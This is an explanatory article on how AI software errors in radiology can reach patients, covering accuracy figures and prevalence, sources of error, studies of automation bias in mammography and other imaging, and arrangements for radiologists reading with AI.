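# Preventing diagnostic errors from AI in radiology: human oversight, workflow design and error reporting

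## How AI is used to read scans, and how its errors reach patients

Radiology is the branch of medicine that diagnoses disease from images of the inside of the body, such as X-rays, mammograms, ultrasound, computed tomography (CT) and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). Over the past decade, hospitals have added artificial intelligence (AI) software that marks suspicious spots, measures organs and tumors, moves urgent scans forward in the queue and, most recently, drafts the written report. The software is sometimes wrong, but its errors do not always lead to a wrong diagnosis because a person usually reviews its output. However, people miss things too, and the software can affect where they look and how carefully. Preventing diagnostic errors from AI therefore means tracing the software's output through to the treatment decision and identifying where someone could catch an error.

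### One scan, from the machine to the signed report

Suppose a woman of 70 falls at home and hits her head. An emergency doctor orders a head CT to look for bleeding inside the skull. A technologist places her in the scanner, which measures X-rays from many angles, and a computer turns the measurements into a stack of cross-sectional images. The scanner sends the stack to the hospital's image archive with a header that gives the patient's identity, the body part and the scanner settings. The scan joins the reading list, the queue of scans that nobody has interpreted yet. The person who interprets it, called the reader, is usually a radiologist, but in some countries can also be a trained radiographer. They scroll through the images, compare them with any older scans, dictate the findings and a conclusion, and sign the report. The emergency doctor uses the signed report to decide between surgery,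 observation and discharge.

All of this was digital before AI arrived. Pouyan Golshani, an interventional radiologist who led a count of AI devices authorized in the United States, thinks this helps explain why so much medical AI is in radiology. In *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026), a press release from his company, GigHz, he points to the common file standards and the systems that already carried each scan to its reader. His study counted authorizations and did not test this explanation.

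AI can be used at almost any point on this route. The earliest is triage software, which analyses a copy of the scan soon after it reaches the archive. The software moves a suspected emergency up the reading list or alerts a clinician, but it doesn't give a diagnosis. For the woman's head CT, it either flags the scan or doesn't, and it doesn't mark where on the image the bleed might be. Triage software made up more than half of the triage, detection and diagnosis products that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorizes medical devices for sale, had cleared by October 2023.

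Other products work while the reader is looking at the images. Detection software draws a box around a suspected lung nodule, fracture or breast lesion. Diagnostic software assigns a score or category, such as a rating from 1 to 10 for how suspicious a lesion is. Some products do both. Many others outline an organ or tumor and compute its volume or diameter. Singh, Bapna and colleagues (2025) sorted 1,016 authorizations in *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices* and found that this kind of quantitative image analysis was the most common application, though its share has fallen recently.

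A newer use of AI is drafting reports. Models that process images and language together can produce a report directly from the scan, which the reader then edits and signs. Most of these models handle chest X-rays, because developers have large public collections that pair chest images with their reports. Hartsock, Koutsoubis and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI in Radiology*, found much less work on CT and MRI. In June 2026 the radiology news site AuntMinnie reported that the FDA had given Breakthrough Device designation to a tool from the company Aidoc that analyses chest X-rays and generates reports. The designation speeds up review but does not permit the company to sell the tool. The FDA is still considering how to regulate devices built on generative AI, and on 18 August 2026 it issued a discussion paper asking for views.

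In autonomous reading, the software issues a result and no person interprets the image. As of October 2023, the FDA had cleared this only for diabetic eye disease screening using photographs of the retina, which is outside radiology.

### What the accuracy figures mean

Most image models in radiology are convolutional neural networks, which pass small filters over the image to pick out local patterns such as edges and textures. Developers train the network on scans that people have labelled, for example as "bleed" or "no bleed", and adjust it until its scores match the labels. The network then gives each new scan a score, such as 0.73, and the software flags the scan if the score reaches a cut-off called the threshold.

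Two figures describe how well the flags fit the truth. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom a reader or an AI correctly marks as positive. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom a reader or an AI correctly marks as negative. A disease that is present but not marked is a false negative; a disease that is marked but not present is a false positive. In principle neither sensitivity nor specificity depends on how common the disease is, which makes them convenient for comparing products. The reader who looks at a flag wants to know something else, namely how likely it is that this flag is right. That is the positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct, and it depends heavily on prevalence, the share of scanned patients who have the disease:

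positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

If an AI with 90 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity reads 10,000 head CTs, of which 5 percent show a bleed, it flags 450 of the 500 bleeds and misses 50. It also wrongly flags 475 of the 9,500 scans without a bleed. Readers therefore see 925 flags, of which 49 percent are correct. In a clinic where 1 percent of scans show a bleed, only about 15 percent of the flags would be correct, even if the software's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same.

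| Per 10,000 head CTs | Bleeds in 5% of scans | Bleeds in 1% of scans |
|---|---|---|
| Scans with a bleed | 500 | 100 |
| Bleeds flagged | 450 | 90 |
| Bleeds missed | 50 | 10 |
| False flags | 475 | 495 |
| Share of flags that are right | 49% | 15% |
| Bleeds among unflagged scans | 50 in 9,075 (about 1 in 180) | 10 in 9,415 (about 1 in 940) |

In the clinic, roughly six in seven flags are false alarms, even though the software is the same. A vendor's figures of "90 percent sensitivity, 95 percent specificity" are not enough for a hospital to tell which of the two columns applies to it. The hospital also needs to know the prevalence of the condition among the patients it scans.

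The bottom row deserves as much attention as the false alarms. Even in the busier setting, a reader goes through about 180 unflagged scans for each bleed the software missed. Readers learn to assume that an unflagged scan is clean, and they are nearly always right. This makes automation bias more likely, which is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion, or the lack of one, against evidence the person could have seen.

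Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. Suppose a lower threshold raises sensitivity to 95 percent and reduces specificity to 88 percent. At 5 percent prevalence, the AI now misses 25 bleeds instead of 50, but raises 1,140 false alarms instead of 475. Whether finding 25 more bleeds is worth 665 more false alarms depends on who has to check the alarms and what other work they would be doing.

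The example assumes that sensitivity is the same at both hospitals, but in practice it varies with the mix of cases. Large, fresh bleeds are easy for both software and people to detect. A clinic that sees mostly small or old bleeds should expect lower sensitivity than the figure in the brochure.

### Where wrong outputs come from

Some faults are present before the software reaches a hospital. If a model's training labels come from old reports, it learns the mistakes in those reports. Models also learn least about the patients who appear least often in their training data. In *From model failure to system harm*, a review of how healthcare AI harms patients, Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026) cite chest X-ray classifiers whose performance differed between patient groups. They add that poor demographic records can limit the audits meant to find these differences.

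Other errors occur when a model is used on scanners or patient populations unlike those in its training set. A different manufacturer's image processing can alter the textures the network relies on in ways a person wouldn't notice. Such changes can also happen slowly at a single hospital, causing one form of drift, a change in performance over time. Poor images, such as those blurred by patient movement or streaked by a metal implant, are a separate problem. A human reader recognizes when a scan is unreadable and asks for another, but the software scores it like any other unless its developers built in a quality check.

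A good model can still have a threshold for flagging scans that doesn't suit the hospital using it. A vendor may choose the threshold on a test set in which half the scans show disease. Where only 1 percent do, the same threshold can give radiologists far more false alarms than correct flags.

Errors can also occur as images and results move between systems. The archive may forward the wrong series of images, or the result may arrive after the reader has signed the report. A stalled server may send no result, which on many displays looks the same as a negative one. Software updates are another source of risk, because a hospital may no longer be running the version it tested. In a 2026 analysis of radiology AI devices that Sebin and Karaman Sebin summarize, 44.9 percent had gone through version updates, and some of the adverse events and recalls were traced to software defects.

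The last source of error is use outside a tool's intended purpose, as when an adult tool is run on children's scans, or a hurried doctor assumes the whole head is normal because a bleed detector raised no alert. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found that almost all registered trials of AI devices excluded children. One of the three radiology trials excluded pregnant women. "Those patients still show up in your emergency department," Cajas Ordóñez said in AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*.

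Nobody knows what share of wrong outputs comes from each of these sources. Regulators receive incident reports without a count of how often people used the device, and, as Sebin and Karaman Sebin point out, the reports rarely distinguish problems with the AI from problems with the hardware, data transfer, workflow or user.

### From a wrong output to a harmed patient

Sebin and Karaman Sebin divide the path to patient harm into five stages: an upstream vulnerability, the AI's behavior, mediation by people and workflow, the decision or system effect, and downstream harm. The case of the woman with the head injury illustrates all five. The developers' training scans contained few thin bleeds along the inner surface of the skull (upstream vulnerability). Her bleed is thin, the score falls below the threshold, and no flag appears (AI behavior). Her scan stays far down the reading list, and a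 tired reader opens it five hours later, notices there is no alert, and looks quickly (human and workflow mediation). The reader signs a report that there is no bleeding, so the emergency doctor sends her home and tells her to keep taking her blood thinner (decision). The bleed grows overnight (harm).

The chain could have ended earlier. If the reader had noticed the thin bright rim and phoned the emergency department, the software would still have made its mistake, but the mistake would not have harmed the patient. A more careful discharge rule for people on blood thinners might have kept her in hospital despite the wrong report. Sebin and Karaman Sebin warn against taking the stages too literally, since real events branch, skip stages and loop back.

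The reader adds less protection when reader and software fail on the same scans. In the example with 500 bleeds, suppose that the reader, working alone, would also miss one bleed in ten. If the reader's misses were unrelated to the software's, only 5 of the 500 bleeds would get past both, but if both missed the same faint bleeds, all 50 would. The software can also cause this overlap, because a reader who relaxes when no flag appears will miss more of the bleeds that the AI missed. Much of the debate over safeguards is about how to keep the reader's errors independent of the software's.

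A correct output can also cause harm. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe three ways this can happen: a threshold that sends more patients for follow-up than clinics can absorb, an interface that encourages people to rely on the software when they should not, and a rollout that gives clinicians new checking work without the time or authority to do it. The first can happen in radiology when software correctly marks every tiny lung nodule, most of them harmless. Follow-up scans then fill the CT schedule and a patient with a real tumor waits longer for a scan, although no measure of accuracy would show an error.

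Few studies follow an AI output all the way to the patient, and the best example that Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe comes from outside imaging. In 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya, where clinicians consulted a large language model, reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 encounters (7.8 percent). Clinicians stopped fewer than half of these, and 67 went into the final documentation. A later randomized trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days, and its investigators attributed no serious adverse event to the software. Even a trial of that size can miss rare injuries, and 14 days is a short follow-up. Still, the counts of bad outputs, bad records and injured patients can differ widely, so a hospital that tracks only one of them knows little about the other two.

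Sebin and Karaman Sebin place a control at each of the five stages. The first checks that the training target and data are valid, and the second that the model works locally. The others check that users can exercise real oversight, that downstream services can cope, and that staff report incidents in a form others can learn from. The scheme is sensible, but they call their controls testable safeguards rather than a validated standard, and concede that there is little evidence so far that such governance reduces harm to patients.

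### How much is in use, and how much anyone has tested

The FDA updated its public list of AI-enabled devices on 4 September 2026, according to its change log, *CDRH New*. The vendor IntuitionLabs counted 1,614 entries in that version, the most recent of them authorized on 29 June. The latest radiology count is from another vendor, RT Medical, which found 1,164 radiology devices among the 1,524 listed at the end of March 2026, or 76 percent. If that share held, the September list contains roughly 1,230 radiology devices. FDA authorizations of AI devices have grown steeply, from an average of fewer than two a year between 1995 and 2014 to 331 in 2025, according to Golshani's count, reported in AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*.

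These totals count products authorized for sale. They do not measure how many hospitals use a product or how many scans it processes. The FDA also cautions that its list is incomplete.

Of the 1,430 devices in Golshani's count, 1,376 were authorized through the route called 510(k), which requires the manufacturer to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, but not that patients do better. Abulibdeh and colleagues searched for registered trials and publications on the 1,357 devices authorized by 5 December 2025, after removing duplicates. Thirty-four devices had a registered trial. In 28 of the 34 trials, the main endpoint was diagnostic accuracy or some other stand-in for health, and only three measured an outcome that patients would feel, such as death, serious illness or the ability to function. Among the large specialties, radiology had the lowest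 share of devices with a registered trial, at 3 of 1,059.

The count is probably too low. Abulibdeh and colleagues found the trials through links in the FDA's summaries, so they could have missed trials that a university or screening program ran later on a product already on sale. Even with a generous correction, the great majority of radiology AI products would have no public evidence on patient outcomes.

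Ideally, the error rate of AI would be compared with that of radiologists working alone. Radiologists usually quote an error rate of 3 to 5 percent across all studies in daily practice, and a miss rate of about 30 percent among abnormal studies. The 30 percent figure goes back to work on chest films that the American radiologist Leo Henry Garland published in 1949. The two figures are compatible. If one study in eight is abnormal and readers miss 30 percent of those, the overall error rate is just under 4 percent.

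Neither is a firm baseline. Error rates from the film and screening methods of the 1940s are a poor guide to error rates on modern CT. Later estimates mostly rest on a second radiologist rereading the first one's cases, and when the two disagree, either could be wrong. Reviewers who already know the eventual diagnosis also find signs on old scans that nobody could fairly have expected the first reader to see. And the rates count trivial and fatal errors together. So a claim that a product "beats radiologists" needs a comparison on the same scans against a solid reference, such as surgery, biopsy or follow-up. Comparing a vendor's 90 percent sensitivity with Garland's 30 percent miss rate does not support such a claim.

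ECRI, a US nonprofit that evaluates medical technology and collects safety reports, ranked AI in diagnosis first among its ten patient safety concerns for 2026. ECRI's *AI use in diagnostic care, rural care access* warns that diagnostic AI without strong safeguards and clinical oversight can lead to missed, delayed or incorrect diagnoses. ECRI's *Navigating the AI Diagnostic Dilemma* attributes this risk to biased training data, wrong outputs that look authoritative, and clinicians who come to depend on the tools and lose some of their own critical judgment. The concern covers AI in diagnosis generally, including software that interprets symptoms as well as imaging.

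First place on this list reflects expert judgment. Advisory Board's *ECRI names the top 10 patient safety concerns* (2026) reports that ECRI and its affiliate, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, proposed topics backed by literature and event reports, invited nominations from members and the public, and had a panel of their own experts evaluate the candidates. The ranking shows what well-informed people fear most this year, not how many patients have been injured, and no count of injured patients exists for AI in radiology.

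## What happens to a reader when the AI is wrong

When AI software misjudges a scan, it can mislead the reader in two ways. In an error of omission, the software fails to mark disease and the reader misses it too. In an error of commission, the software marks something harmless or assigns the wrong category, and the reader agrees. These errors count as automation bias only if the reader could have reached the right answer from the images. Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later documented it among clinicians using software that advises them, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning.

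### Why readers go along with a wrong output

In the case of the woman with the head injury, the reader may have missed the thin bleed that the software did not flag because of a lapse of attention. With no alert on the screen, they may have scrolled faster, so that their eyes never reached the thin bright rim or passed over it too briefly for them to notice it. Or they may have seen the rim, wondered about a bleed, and trusted the software to flag a real one. A rule that makes readers search the whole scan would help with lapses of attention, but it would do little for a reader who looked straight at the bleed and dismissed it.

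Some trust in the software is reasonable. Suppose the reader would put the chance of a bleed at 30 percent from the rim alone. If the AI has 90 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity, as in the earlier example, the missing flag should lower this estimate to about 4 percent by Bayes' rule. But the 90 percent figure is an average over bleeds of all sizes. If the software catches only half of the thin ones, the estimate should fall only to 18 percent, which is far too high to send someone home. A conscientious reader can therefore rely on the AI too much by applying its average accuracy to a type of case where it performs much worse.

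Errors of commission have similar explanations. A mark draws the eye to one spot, and the reader then looks for features that fit it. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) suggests that advice anchors physicians to one diagnosis and directs their attention towards whatever supports it. Readers may also assume that the software detected something too faint for them to see. Fear of legal consequences is another reason. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), two radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up a finding the AI had marked even if they doubted it.

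Some evidence suggests that attention and trust both affect how readers respond to AI output. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents why they had changed their readings of mammograms after seeing AI output. When they changed the BI-RADS category, their reasons were split fairly evenly among a finding they had overlooked, greater trust in the AI than in their own judgment, and other or unclear reasons. When only their confidence changed, the main reason they gave was trust. These are self-reports, and people don't always know why they changed their minds.

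### Planted errors in mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, ran the experiment that later work most often builds on. They asked 27 radiologists to assign a category to each of 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale (Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System). Category 1 means there is nothing to report, 2 a benign finding, and 3 a probably benign finding that usually calls for an early repeat scan. Categories 4 and 5 mean suspicious and highly suggestive of cancer, and normally lead to a biopsy. (Categories 0 and 6 are for incomplete examinations and cancers already proven.)

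The investigators chose a suggested category for each mammogram, but the radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI system. The first 10 were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Reader experience | Number of readers | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
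| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the AI's suggestions were right, but when the suggestions were wrong, even the very experienced readers chose the correct category less than half the time. The inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, scoring 4.0 on the investigators' measure of bias, compared with 1.2 for the very experienced readers. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* reported that the inexperienced readers were also less confident in their own ratings.

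The fall from 79.7 to 19.8 percent combines the help radiologists got from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones, because they never read these mammograms without a suggestion. Not every wrong category affects the patient. A woman whose mammogram belongs in category 1 goes home just the same if the reader chooses 2, but choosing 2 for a mammogram that belongs in 4 could leave a cancer untreated. *Augmentation or erosion?* also cautions against applying the figures to clinical practice, because the AI system was simulated. The 30 percent error rate among the 40 test cases is another reason for caution, though it's hard to say which way it biases the result. Frequent errors give readers more chances to become suspicious, so they might be less prepared for a rare error in a hospital.

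AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a more recent experiment that did include unaided reading. Filippo Pesapane, a radiologist at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan, and his team had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. The team made 30 percent of the AI's suggestions wrong but plausible by shifting them one category. The readers followed the wrong suggestion in 65 of 180 readings (36.1 percent) when they saw it before deciding, and in nearly as many when they saw it afterwards. The rate was 41.7 percent among the least experienced readers and 30.0 percent among the most experienced. Each group had only two readers, so this is weak evidence that experience makes a difference.

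### Agreeing with a wrong AI is not always being misled by it

Published rates of automation bias vary widely, partly because investigators count different things. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomized trial in pathology, which uses microscope images of tissue. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and the pathologist's diagnosis matched the wrong prediction in 93 of them. In 81 of those 93, the same pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. In the other 12, the pathologist changed from a right diagnosis to a wrong one. Those 12 are 10 percent of the AI's errors. Counting all 93 matches as automation bias would give a rate of 78 percent, but would include cases the pathologists also got wrong without the AI.

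*AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* found that readers went along with 70 percent of the AI's misses and a similar share of its false alarms. These figures measure agreement with the AI, so they don't show how many readers would have been right without it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, used a stricter definition of automation bias and found it in about 7 percent of cases. Its pathologists more often made the opposite error, keeping their first assessment whether or not the AI was right.

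### Whether the "AI" label matters

Readers might defer to AI because they think it is objective, or they might follow advice whatever its source. Gaube and colleagues tested this by changing the stated source of the same advice. They showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, along with diagnostic advice that was accurate in six cases and inaccurate in two. Human experts had prepared all of the advice, but half the participants saw it labelled as coming from an AI system and the rest as coming from an experienced radiologist.

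The radiologists rated the advice as worse when it carried the AI label, but they followed it just as often. Whatever the label, their diagnostic accuracy was about 40 percent higher with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice. For the other physicians, the difference was about 38 percent. A radiologist who says they are skeptical of AI may still rely on it, so a hospital can't measure reliance by asking staff how much they trust the software.

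Individuals responded to inaccurate advice very differently. Among the radiologists, 28 percent gave the wrong diagnosis both times and 28 percent rejected the advice both times. Among the other physicians, 42 percent were wrong both times and 17 percent rejected the advice both times. Gaube and colleagues found no personal characteristic that predicted who would be susceptible. Each person received inaccurate advice only twice, so some of the variation must be luck. Gaube and colleagues list other limits, such as the web-based format and a sample skewed towards less experienced physicians.

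In contrast to earlier evidence, a newer experiment suggests that radiologists correct more errors when they know whether an opinion came from a person or an AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) gave four radiologists mammograms on which either a person or an AI had already marked suspicious areas. The radiologists corrected an error in 19.1 percent of readings when they were told the source, compared with 13.6 percent when it was hidden. They were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong opinion when it came from the AI, mostly by rejecting false positives. One co-author works for the company that makes the software.

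The two results are less contradictory than they look. Gaube's experiment used identical advice under both labels, so only the label could make a difference. In Sossavi's, the AI made different mistakes from the human readers, and many of its false alarms were benign calcium deposits that a radiologist could easily recognize. The disclosure result suggests that a label can make readers more careful, at least in a small study whose participants had seen a summary of the software's common failures.

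### Where readers look when the AI misses a cancer

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) used a real AI system and tracked the readers' eyes. The ten readers worked in England's national breast screening service and had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms without AI, then the same 60 six weeks later with a commercial product from Lunit. The software drew a prompt on any region it scored at 10 or more on a scale from 0 to 100. The investigators deliberately included many cases the software got wrong. It missed the cancer in 14 cases and put false prompts on 14 mammograms without cancer. It marked the cancer correctly in 26 cases and correctly left the other 6 unmarked.

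On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, median sensitivity fell from 71 percent without AI to 39 percent with it. The median reader found 10 of the 14 alone and five or six with AI. This is stronger evidence of harm than the Dratsch experiment, because the same readers had found many of these cancers in the same images six weeks earlier. If they remembered any cases, that should have helped them in the second round.

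The eye tracker counted fixations, the moments when the gaze rests on one spot. On the missed cancers, the rate fell from 0.47 to 0.44 per second. Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026) interprets this as reduced search effort that left lesions undetected. But the difference is only about one fixation every 33 seconds, and readings without prompts took a median of 25 seconds. Losing one fixation per mammogram could hardly explain missing a third of the cancers, unless it was the fixation on the cancer itself. Readers may also have looked at some of the cancers and discounted them, which would fit the trust explanation. A fixation rate averaged over the whole case cannot distinguish between these explanations.

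Readers wrongly recalled fewer of the 14 mammograms with false prompts when they used AI, which is surprising because the prompts should have made them more suspicious. Specificity on these mammograms rose from 21 to 39 percent. In one example from AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on a normal mammogram when reading alone. With AI, which showed three prompts with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, only two did. Low scores beside the prompts may have reassured readers. Their fixations on the false-alarm cases also became slightly shorter, from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds, which is consistent with a quicker look.

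The results could have another explanation, because all ten readers did the unaided round first. If they had become less willing to recall women by the second round, for reasons unrelated to the AI's individual prompts, they would have missed more cancers and cleared more healthy women, as they did. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* reports the same combination with AI support, a 7 percent fall in sensitivity and a 28 percent rise in specificity. However, according to Hall, the readers' gaze changed only on cases where the AI was wrong, which is evidence against a general shift. Randomizing the order of the rounds would have made the cause much clearer.

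The study has other limits. It included ten readers and 14 missed cancers, all the prompts came from one vendor's software, and the readers had little experience of working with AI. The software was also wrong on nearly half the cases. The 39 percent is therefore not an estimate of the share of AI-missed cancers that a screening program would find, but the direction of the effect is a serious concern.

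Experience seems to protect readers better against false marks than against missing ones. In Kim and colleagues' study, nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, bulges in the arteries of the brain, on 20 MRI scans of blood vessels. Where the AI had made a false mark, the least experienced readers were certain there was no aneurysm in 19 of 30 ratings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. They recommended a follow-up MRI 21 times with AI, compared with 9 without it. The most experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 ratings with or without AI. An experienced reader can examine the spot a false mark points to, but has no such prompt when the AI misses an aneurysm. Many of the readers assumed that the vendor had tuned the product to catch nearly everything, and they worried little about what it might miss.

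### When the same change of gaze helps

*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025) also tracked readers' eyes, but found that readers performed better with AI. Twelve breast radiologists from 10 institutions read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, with and without AI. The main measure, the area under the curve (AUC), rose from 0.93 without AI to 0.97 with it. AUC is the chance that a reader gives a randomly chosen cancer case a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Sensitivity rose from 81.7 to 87.2 percent and specificity from 89.0 to 91.1 percent, but both changes were small enough to be due to chance.

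The readers in this study also looked at less of the breast when they had AI. Their fixations covered 9.5 percent of the breast area instead of 11.1 percent, while the time they spent on actual lesions rose from 4.4 to 5.4 seconds. Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search, and on their cases it was. But if the AI had failed to mark a cancer elsewhere in the breast, searching a smaller area could have led the reader to miss it.

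Gommers warned that overreliance on AI could cause missed cancers or unnecessary recalls. She added in the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) that the risk is relatively low because AI can perform as well as radiologists on mammograms. But while better software makes fewer errors, it doesn't make readers more likely to catch the remaining ones, and it could make them less likely to look for them.

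Readers can also trust AI too little. In an accompanying editorial, Jeremy Wolfe of Harvard Medical School pointed out that the AI alone had outperformed the readers using it. They "could have had more faith in this AI", he said in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. Researchers call the rejection of good automated advice algorithmic aversion. It may have influenced radiologists in ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial with about 55,000 women. The trade publication DOTmed reports that the radiologists recalled 4.6 percent of the women flagged only by the AI, against 14.2 percent of those flagged by only one radiologist.

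### How good the AI must be for the help to outweigh the harm

In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane contrasts Taib's results with a study published a week later in the same journal, in which AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection closer to that of breast specialists. He concludes that such findings differ because of the person reading with the software. The person surely matters, but how often the AI was right in each test explains much of the conflict.

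Let *p* be the share of cancers that the AI marks. On those cancers the reader's sensitivity rises by *g*, and on the rest it falls by *h*. The net change in sensitivity is the gain weighted by how often it occurs, minus the loss weighted in the same way:

net change = *pg* − (1 − *p*)*h*

Setting this to zero and solving for *p* gives the break-even point:

*p* = *h* / (*g* + *h*)

In Taib's results, *h* is 0.32, the fall from 71 to 39 percent. If *g* is 0.08, a value chosen for illustration, the break-even point is 0.32 / 0.40, or 0.80. An AI would then help these readers find more cancers overall if it marked more than 80 percent of them, and would do harm if it marked fewer.

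| Share of cancers the AI marks | Extra cancers found, per 1,000 | Cancers lost, per 1,000 | Net change | Net change if *h* were 0.16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 52 | 112 | −60 | −4 |
| 80% | 64 | 64 | 0 | +32 |
| 90% | 72 | 32 | +40 | +56 |
| 95% | 76 | 16 | +60 | +68 |

The top row matches the mix in Taib's test set, where the AI marked 26 of 40 cancers. The 5.5-point rise in sensitivity that Gommers observed would correspond to an AI that marks about 94 percent of cancers. The same readers, with the same weakness, could therefore produce worrying results in one study and encouraging results in the other. This shows only that the two results are compatible, since *g* is a guess and the rise in Gommers's study could be due to chance.

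The last column is relevant to prevention. If an AI marks 90 percent of cancers, halving the reader's loss on the cancers it doesn't mark would let the reader catch 16 more of every 1,000 cancers. To match that with better software, the vendor would have to raise the share it marks from 90 to 94 percent.

The break-even point also depends heavily on the reader's experience. In Kim's study, AI raised the least experienced readers' sensitivity for aneurysms from 0.69 to 1.00, a gain of 0.31, and the most experienced readers' from 0.94 to 0.97. Combining those gains with Taib's loss of 0.32 gives break-even points of 51 percent for the novices and 91 percent for the experts. The experts' point is higher because they already find nearly every aneurysm, so they gain little when the AI is right but could still lose much when it is wrong. This calculation is crude because it mixes two diseases and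 two types of scan, and the novices' loss may well be larger than 0.32, which would raise their break-even point.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, an experiment with X-rays, measured the effects of correct and incorrect AI output on the same participants. They gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's output, and could then change their answer. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. On those figures, the AI needs to be right only 26 percent of the time for the gains to offset the losses. For the students in the study, the gain was 13.0 points and the loss 9.6, which raises that threshold to 42 percent. These figures concern overall accuracy on healthy and diseased patients together, so they aren't directly comparable with the 80 percent for cancers.

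The formula leaves out false positives, so an AI could pass the test while leading to biopsies for many healthy women. It also treats all cancers as equal. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reported on a screening study in which the cancers that AI missed were commonly smaller and had not spread microscopically to the lymph nodes. Missing one of those may do less harm than missing a large tumor, although screening exists to find small cancers. The formula also doesn't account for which women benefit and which are harmed. At 90 percent, 40 more women per 1,000 have their cancer found, but 32 women have a cancer missed that the reader would have caught without the software.

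Its most doubtful assumption is that *h* stays the same as *p* changes. In an editorial that Hall quotes, Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna warned that even experienced radiologists who are used to an AI performing well might overlook a change in its performance after a software update. If readers check less carefully as the software improves, *h* rises with *p*, and part of the expected benefit disappears. Taib's readers had little experience with AI and saw it fail often, so we cannot infer from their results how large *h* becomes after a year of working with software that is almost always right.

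## Who reads first: ways to combine radiologist and AI

The harm from a wrong AI output depends partly on when the reader sees it and on whether anyone else reads the scan. Hospitals control both. They can show the AI's marks from the start (concurrent reading) or only after the reader has formed an opinion (second-reader use). They can also replace one of two human readers with AI, use its score to decide how many people read a scan, let it clear normal scans alone, or have it check reports already signed by a radiologist. Most of these arrangements have been tried in breast screening, starting with software much older than today's AI.

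### Computer-aided detection in mammography

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software began marking suspicious spots on mammograms in the late 1990s. It looked for features that engineers had designed by hand, and it made many false marks. The radiologist was meant to read the mammogram first, then switch on the marks and look again.

Researchers hoped that one radiologist with computer-aided detection (CAD) could match two without it. Many European screening programs have two radiologists read every mammogram, but "double reading is not feasible for most practices", the researcher Gromet said in AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*. His study found that CAD raised a single reader's sensitivity with only a small increase in recalls, in which women are called back for more tests. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, a multicenter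 randomized trial, also concluded that one reader with CAD could be an alternative to two readers.

American clinics adopted CAD before anyone had studied it on a large scale in ordinary practice. Within three years of FDA approval, 10 percent of the country's mammography facilities were using it, Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, said in Health Imaging's *Study questions value of CAD for mammography*. His team then did such a study, *Influence of computer-aided detection on performance of screening mammography* (Fenton, Taplin and colleagues, 2007), which covered more than 222,000 women screened at 43 facilities between 1998 and 2002, according to AuntMinnie's *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism*.

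Seven of the facilities used CAD. Contemporary OB/GYN's *Computer-aided detection reduces mammogram accuracy* reports that specificity fell from 90.2 to 87.2 percent with CAD, so false alarms rose from 98 to 128 per 1,000 women without cancer. Biopsies increased by 19.7 percent, while the rate of cancer detection did not change. Sensitivity rose slightly, but the rise could have been due to chance. MDedge's *Computer-aided detection cut mammogram accuracy* adds that most of the rise came from carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk duct and may never do so.

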